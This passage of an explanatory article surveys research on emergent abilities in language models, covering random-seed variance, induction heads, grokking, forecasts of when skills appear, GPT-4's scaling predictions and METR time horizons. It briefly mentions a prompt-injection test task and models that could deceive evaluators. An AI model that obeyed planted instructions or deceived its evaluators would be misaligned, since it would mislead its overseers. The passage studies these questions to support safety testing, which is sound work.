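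Zhao and colleagues found such differences in a second task, counting upwards over longer stretches than in training, with 250 runs per model size. When they connected the results of runs that shared a seed number across model sizes, one seed gave a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line. The starting values at two sizes are unrelated even when the seed is the same, so each point on such a curve is an independent sample.

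When the researchers made the counting networks wider without adding layers, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose, and so did the average score. The successful runs got steadily better, so the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded. Someone who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that a moderate increase in size damages the skill.

### Larger models and grammar

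Training a large language model 200 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

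When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they never learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. The seed therefore mainly affected whether a run relearned how to answer, rather than whether it knew any law or chemistry. Because most of each network was already trained, the experiment cannot show how much full pre-training runs would differ.

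In a third task, networks turned statements into questions. Given "The boy who can swim is hungry", a model that has learned English sentence structure produces "Is the boy who can swim hungry?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Can the boy who swim is hungry?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Networks with three layers scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 runs reached 100%, and some fell to 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

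Averaging over seeds removes some jumps but not all of them. In this task, the average over 80 runs jumped from near zero to about 80% when the researchers increased the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule to 10%.

### Why this is not a metric effect

If the metric caused the split between runs, a less strict metric should bring runs of the same size close together. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the addition task by replacing exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This loss changes continuously, but the runs still formed two groups. It keeps some of the strictness of exact match, though, because a single badly predicted digit determines the result.

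The evidence from MMLU is better because it uses ordinary loss on the answers. With the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (*p* < 0.001). In some mixtures, loss separated groups of weak runs that accuracy did not distinguish. Yet the general training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, and a developer could not have used them to tell which runs had the skill. This qualifies the link that Du and colleagues found between loss and scores, which they had tested mainly on one run per model size.

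Berti and colleagues treat this as a third position in the dispute, alongside fixed thresholds and metric effects. On this view, an individual model either has the skill or lacks it, as those who believe in emergence say, but the odds that a model acquires it can change gradually, as their critics would expect.

### How much seeds matter on ordinary tests

The seed seems to matter little for most published benchmarks. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Together with the originals, these gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had spikes in training loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining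 Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

These averages can be stable even when particular skills are not. If a test covers 100 independent skills and each run has an even chance of acquiring each one, the runs' totals will typically differ from the average by only about 5 points, but any two runs will disagree on about half the skills. Pythia shows some sign of this. Runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. However, every model scored at about chance level on several of the harder tests, so those tests could not have revealed whether some runs had a skill that others lacked.

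### What attention does

Zhao and colleagues showed that runs differ, but they didn't show what happens inside a network when it acquires a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the token needs, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the information it passes on. To update token *i*, the head multiplies its query with the key of each token *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score *s<sub>ij</sub>*.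 It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

*w<sub>ij</sub>* = e<sup>*s<sub>ij</sub>*</sup> / (sum of e<sup>*s<sub>im</sub>*</sup> over all the tokens *m* that the head can read)

Finally, the head multiplies each of those tokens' values by its weight and adds up the results. The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. An untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly, so its output is close to an average of the values. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on one or a few tokens.

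One of the study's tasks was to continue a repeated string. The model reads the digits from 1 to 9, then the same digits again up to 8, and has to predict 9. Two kinds of head can solve this together:

1. A previous-token head puts its weight on the token just before. After it has acted, the numbers representing the first 9 also contain the information that an 8 came before it.
2. A copy head in a later layer starts from the final 8 and searches for a token that followed an earlier 8. It finds the first 9.
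3. The copy head passes on the value of that 9, and the model gives 9 a high probability as the next token.

The second head has nothing to search for until the first has formed, and the first contributes little to this task without the second. This helps explain why training on the task need not produce gradual improvement. Researchers call such a pair an induction circuit, and the second head an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already described an abrupt change in training when these heads form. The change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it appeared in small models trained on different data.

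### Jumps when a pattern forms

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models trained from ten random seeds, using copies saved during training. They counted a skill as acquired once the model ranked the correct next token as most likely. All ten runs learned the string-copying task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The pass-or-fail rule did not create this jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

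At the same point in training, some attention heads changed from nearly even weights to clear previous-token and copy patterns. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, without changing its parameters. The patterns from the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already use the information once it reached the right place, but lacked the attention patterns to move it there.

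The result held for three more tasks, including one in which a model must identify which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. Before the jump, the attention head that the researchers examined put much of its weight on the wrong name, John. Afterwards, it put most of its weight on the correct name, Mary.

These jumps are less dramatic than they first appear, for two reasons. First, the saved copies are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart over most of training, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Second, the main results follow one example at a time, and the jumps came at different times for different examples of the same task, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different copying examples overlapped about five times as much as random sets would,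 which suggests that the models use partly shared mechanisms for these examples.

To see what makes a pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle in which each of 16 output bits depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network isn't told which bits matter, and there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Patterns involving about half the bits, where there are the most combinations, were the hardest to learn. With eight relevant bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, it solved the puzzle in under 1,000.

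Networks with more heads learned faster, and the researchers suspect that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 2%, at least one head would succeed 18% of the time in a network with ten heads, and 87% of the time with a hundred. The odds of success would then rise smoothly, as Zhao and colleagues observed, even though each run either learns the pattern or does not. But the researchers are guessing that the heads are independent, and all the language models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on elementary skills.

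### Grokking and hidden progress

A network may also be making progress that its test scores do not show. The standard example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in *Grokking* after training small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. In one run, a network was trained on half the entries of a division table for the numbers 0 to 96. It had almost memorised them within 1,000 steps, but could barely fill in the other half before step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on the other half.

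Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during such a wait. Their network added numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They analysed its parameters and found that it places each number at an angle on a circle and adds by combining rotations. For each candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is largest when *c* is correct. It does this for five values of *k*, called frequencies, and the five waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

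Knowing the method allowed them to measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They computed the loss using only the five frequencies, and separately the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Training fell into three phases:

- Until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised its examples.
- From then until about epoch 9,400, it built the rotation method. Ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training examples and the unseen ones, while both special measures changed steadily.
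- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums shot up.

The visible jump therefore came after the network had built the general method. Weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pushing parameters towards zero, caused the jump by removing the memorised solution once the network had one that worked with smaller parameters. Grokking differs from the jumps in Pythia, where the ability to predict the training text itself improves suddenly.

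These measures have a serious drawback as a warning system, because Nanda and colleagues had to finish training the network before they knew which five frequencies to measure. They also write that they could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come.

### Forecasting the moment within a run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to use hidden progress to forecast when a skill would appear. The skill was again copying repeated sequences, this time in two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. A previous-token head has to form first, so Howe used it as the precursor and set an alarm to go off when the head's score passed a fixed level. The skill counted as present when repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 units, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about seven.

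Thirty runs with different seeds acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill, and the runs triggered it in almost the same order as they acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so in practice it detected the jump as it happened.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the forecast intervals and tested them on the other 15. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the true moment in all 15 test runs, against a target of 90%. With so few test runs, a method that is right 82% of the time would still score 15 out of 15 about once in 20 attempts. But Howe also publicly committed to the rule before training new models with different settings, and the intervals contained the true moment in 10 out of 10 cases for a wider network and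 9 out of 10 for a new language.

To check for false alarms, Howe built 33 runs that could not learn the skill. Some had no repetition in their training data, so there was nothing to learn it from, and others had a single layer, so the two heads could not work in sequence. The simple alarm passed its first tests but failed in a "trap" language, where knowing the previous token is useful in itself. A previous-token head formed in all ten blocked runs in that language and set off ten false alarms. An alarm that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour produced no false alarms in any of the 33 runs.

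The lead of 975 steps did not stay fixed either. When Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), the gap between the alarm and the skill more than doubled. Over 80 runs, the proportion stayed roughly constant, with the alarm coming after about 84% of the training steps needed to reach the skill. A forecast based on this proportion was right in all five further runs at a new learning rate.

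There may be no comparable warning of the precursor itself. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically how a single attention head learns to copy the previous token. They found that with standard attention, this pattern appears discontinuously once the amount of training data passes a critical value, with "no precursor signal". With a simplified form of attention that leaves out the exponentials, it appears gradually. They compared networks trained on different amounts of data, while Howe followed single runs over time, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that a skill made of several parts can be forecast once the first part exists, but that the first part may appear without warning.

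### One run at the frontier

Howe says none of this has been established for frontier models. A developer usually trains only one such model, so there are no runs from other random starts for calibrating an interval and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. Smaller models could supply both, but the alarm would then have to work with a different training recipe. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under familiar conditions no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed.

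A larger obstacle is knowing what to watch. Researchers had studied induction heads for years before Howe used their precursor, and copying a string is one of the simplest skills a language model has. Nobody has a comparable list of the internal components a model would use to deceive an evaluator or plan a cyberattack. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

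The findings on seeds also affect how to interpret a safety test. The seed hardly matters for a skill that nearly every run acquires, but a frontier model's newest abilities are more likely to be ones that only some runs would acquire. If so, a test showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is better evidence about that model than about its training recipe. A second run of the same recipe, or a competitor's run of a similar one, might produce a model with the ability, so each new model would need its own test.

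Developers could get earlier notice of a skill by training more small models. If 10% of runs at some size acquire the skill, training 22 models instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90%. If each run used a hundredth of the large model's compute, the 22 runs would use less than a quarter of its compute. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast for a larger model needs two estimates, one for the chance that a run succeeds and one for how well a successful run performs. A curve drawn through one run per size mixes the two.

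## Predicting GPT-4's abilities from smaller models

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict its final loss and how often it would solve a set of programming problems. Both predictions were close to the actual results.

OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's abilities partly for practical reasons. A developer can test many settings on a small model but cannot afford to repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's, so it needs methods that behave the same way at every scale. In its March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI described the model as its first large one whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance. It also called predicting future capabilities an important part of safety that gets too little attention.

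### The two forecasts

For the first forecast, OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

to a series of small models. *C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the floor below which loss cannot fall. OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4 but with a ten-thousandth of the compute or less. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from that run.

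The second forecast used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, over a chosen group of problems,

−(average of ln pass rate) = *αC*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *α* and *k* are positive constants. This has the same shape as the algebra in the mirage paper, because −ln of the chance of getting every token right is the sum of the losses on the tokens. This time OpenAI extrapolated from models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

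An average of logarithms differs from the usual benchmark score, which averages the pass rates themselves. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its ordinary average is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 10%. The formula also can't be used when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

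This is better evidence than a smooth curve drawn afterwards, because OpenAI recorded the forecast before it knew the answer. But outsiders can't repeat it. Berti and colleagues note that the methodology remains undisclosed, and OpenAI gave the formulas but not the sizes of the models or their training data. OpenAI also excluded problems that small models never solved, which are the cases people usually mean by emergence. Its forecast covered how fast models would go from solving a problem occasionally to solving it often.

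### A small error over a thousandfold increase

Suppose the largest of a developer's small models passes a typical problem 5% of the time. Then −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. If *k* is 0.20, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this value by 10<sup>−0.20</sup>, or 0.63. After three such increases, the value is 3.0 × 0.63³ ≈ 0.75, and the pass rate is e<sup>−0.75</sup>, or 47%.

The table starts from the same 5% and varies only the slope.

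| Fitted slope *k* | 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 12% | 22% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 30% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 39% | 59% |

At ten times the compute, the three forecasts are within 7 points of each other. At a thousand times, they are 24 points apart.

An error of this size in the slope is easy to make. With a slope of 0.20, a model with a tenth of the compute of the 5% model should pass about 0.9% of the time, or 9 times in 1,000 attempts. By chance, it could instead pass 5 or 14 times. A line through the two models' results would then have a slope of about 0.25 or 0.15, giving a forecast of about 59% or 35% for the large model. More models and more attempts reduce the error, which is one reason to fit a whole series.

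### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's formula assumes that more compute always helps. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, asked people to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries. One of them was Hindsight Neglect, which OpenAI used as its example of a capability that is still hard to predict.

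Each question describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person was right to take it. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so the right answer is no. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The answers in these examples are correct, but they fit judging a bet by its result equally as well as judging it by its odds.

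The smallest models did about as well as guessing, but from about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, models began to do worse. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models could pick up the easy rule and so consistently gave the wrong answer.

Then the trend turned. A Google team, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the test on four sizes of PaLM:

| PaLM parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Hindsight Neglect |
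|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4×10<sup>20</sup> | 47% |
| 8 billion | 3.7×10<sup>22</sup> | 20% |
| 62 billion | 2.9×10<sup>23</sup> | 45% |
| 540 billion | 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> | 88% |

Anyone who extrapolated from the two smallest models would have expected the largest to fail almost every time. A few months later, GPT-4 reversed the trend in OpenAI's own models. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only the easy "distractor" task, while the largest can ignore it and do the intended task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

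Size may not fully explain GPT-4's result, because McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the GPT-4 model OpenAI tested had received further training from human feedback, which might have helped. The prompt also matters. When the Google team added one example with the reasoning written out, the dip disappeared, and the four PaLM models scored 55%, 57%, 91% and 97%. The task has since become easy, and most models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, were nearly perfect on it.

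Other tasks showed the same kind of reversal as Hindsight Neglect. As PaLM models got larger, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven winning tasks, fell on four, and rose throughout on only one. On the contest's Prompt Injection task, which tests whether a model ignores instructions planted in its input, some models improved with scale and then got worse, so a developer who had seen only the improvement would have been wrongly reassured.

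### Counting rare successes

The most direct way to extend OpenAI's method is to measure small models more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice. The estimated success rate is successes divided by attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 gets an estimate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. The researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts.

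The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of the largest one. Their formula is nearly the same as OpenAI's, but uses model size instead of compute. They fitted it to the average for a whole test, and also to each problem separately because performance improves earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. For problems with too few successes, they estimated the pass rate from the loss on the correct answer.

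| Test | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the forecast in the last row was off by 19%. The extrapolation was also short. They scaled the training text with model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

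Some tasks did not fit the formula. The team tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, scores rose faster and faster relative to the fitted formula, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that a large model can solve such a task by either of two internal mechanisms. One works better in small models but improves slowly. The other starts out worse but improves quickly, and test scores mostly reflect the first until the second overtakes it. A model with two mechanisms fits the curves well, but the researchers fitted it after the fact and describe their check of the idea as superficial.

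They also rule out a popular explanation for such acceleration, namely that the task needs several reasoning steps. If each step follows the scaling law, the whole chain improves more slowly as models grow, because the slowest-improving step comes to limit it.

Repeated sampling gets expensive when each attempt is long. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would spend $3 million to $5 million, on average, to see one success. Smaller models cost less to run but succeed less often.

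### Why wrong answers matter

PassUntil cannot handle multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced another difficulty with these tests by following the calculation of a score step by step.

A model first assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including the correct answer. The scoring program then keeps only the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to 1, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4 after rescaling, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.6. Predicting the 0.4 exactly is therefore not enough to predict the score.

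The researchers measured how much each scoring step reduces predictability, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the raw log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did after the probabilities were rescaled to the listed options, and right-or-wrong scoring reduced the share further. The Brier score did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

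Probability on the wrong options usually rises with scale too, presumably because a better model gives more probability to any plausible answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they did not try it. Their results suggest this would be hard, because the probability on the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct answer.

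### Using fine-tuning to bring a jump forward

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created one by fine-tuning models on the task. Scores then began to rise at a higher pre-training loss, meaning in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data raised that loss further. They measured this threshold for several amounts of data and extrapolated to estimate where it would fall for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

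They describe a score as flat until loss falls to a value *E*, and as rising in a straight line after that. Fine-tuning on *D* examples changes *E* according to

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *c*

where *k*, *α* and *c* are fitted constants, unrelated to those in OpenAI's formulas. To get the forecast, they set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

The team fitted this to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true starting point, the team's standard for success. They then removed the stronger copies to see how early the method would still have worked. It could predict the starting point ahead of time by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, 3.9 on the maths problems of GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. All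 of these leads are smaller than the increase from GPT-3 to PaLM, which was about eight times.

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss is also generous. Snell and colleagues used the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of the time. They predicted that scores would start to rise after loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That is more than a fourfold increase in size, so a difference of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold one, although many of their errors were much smaller than 0.1. They could not check the APPS forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

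They contrast their forecasts, which extended to models trained with four times as much compute, with OpenAI's, which extended to a model trained with a thousand times as much. OpenAI was forecasting performance on problems that its small models already sometimes solved, while their own small models showed no sign of the ability until they were fine-tuned.

### How often the trends fail

All these results come from tasks that researchers picked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores follow a simple trend by plotting them against loss for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly enough for a standard formula to extrapolate on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend or jumped.

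A trend in one study may not appear in another. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but improved steadily in a second project, which used more answer options. The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a reading test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

The 39% comes from one project's models, and Lourie and colleagues counted sudden improvements as failures even though a different formula might fit them. It is therefore not an estimate of how much of AI progress is predictable. They also say that better techniques may overcome the problem, and two studies from 2026 have made progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the past scores of many public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage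 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. An average over so many tasks can still hide a large error on a task where scores rise suddenly.

In the other study, van Adrichem and colleagues make a test easier with hints. They show the model part of a worked solution, or mix in the predictions of a stronger "teacher" model, so that even small models get some answers right. They then fit one S-shaped curve in which hints and compute can substitute for each other. Suppose that seeing half the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. If a small model scores 26% with the half-solution, a model with a hundred times the compute should score 26% without it.

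The researchers tried this on Delphi, a series of models built for studying scale. Using only models trained with up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which score close to zero on GSM8K, they predicted the score of a 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP model to within 3 points of the true 25.9%, a thousandfold extrapolation that matches OpenAI's. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

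Averaging results over several random seeds made the Delphi forecasts much more accurate. They were off by 3.3 points on average with three seeds at nearly every size, compared with 10.2 points with one seed per size.

The method needs a written solution to every problem, and the best Delphi results also needed the teacher. All the models already existed, so nobody has yet used hints to commit to a prediction in advance, as OpenAI did with its formula. The main comparison also leaves out cases where no model in a family solved anything, so it is weak evidence on false alarms, where the curve predicts an ability that does not appear.

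### What such a forecast can answer

With these methods, a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need to reach a given score on an existing test, as long as the model is trained in much the same way as the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, but only while the pre-training data stay the same. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds depend on a similar condition. A developer who changes the data has to train a new series of small models and fit the curve again.

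This helps with only the first of the four kinds of surprise, which concerns when a known ability arrives. A company worried about hacking could write a hacking test, give it to small models with hints or thousands of attempts, and gain some warning. But the forecast gives an amount of training compute, in FLOP, rather than a date. To convert it to a date, a forecaster has to predict how quickly companies will increase their spending on compute and how soon they will change their training recipe.

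## Forecasts of AI progress for 2025 and 2026 compared with results

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt ran an early forecasting contest, commissioning professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model could then solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and models reached 67.5%. They slightly overestimated how quickly image classifiers would get better at resisting deliberate tampering. The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did well, although the professional forecasters again underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

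### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasters again underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

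Todd had joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI, in August 2025. These are some of the forecasts and results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

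FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. Models passed Todd's forecasts for both by the end of 2025, a year early. Most people had forecast lower scores than Todd, so the typical error was even larger. Todd had expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and models came close to that more than three years sooner.

One reason for these errors is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones, but the new pace continued. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd also gave too little weight to improvements in low scores. A score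 that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and three more doublings would bring it to 32%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was among the more accurate forecasts. By the estimate Todd cites, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

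A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what its makers call the loudest public predictions. Of the five whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four overestimated AI progress. They included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

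Predictions often attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of prominent ones will include many that overshoot. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. Todd's comparison is biased too, because its worst misses were on tests of maths and coding, skills that companies were working hard to improve and where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI separately found that three of four measures of progress had accelerated, all three concentrated in programming and maths. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro therefore probably share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent errors would be.

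### How long a task AI can complete

Most benchmarks are poor for tracking progress over time because models soon get nearly everything right, and the harder test that replaces each one has a different scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that took from a few seconds to several hours, most of them in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may take much less time.

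METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is a fitted constant. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. A horizon of nearly five hours is therefore far from a guarantee that the model can do five hours' work.

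Time horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But estimates become imprecise when a model can do nearly every task in the set. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show whether the model was above the trend.

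METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

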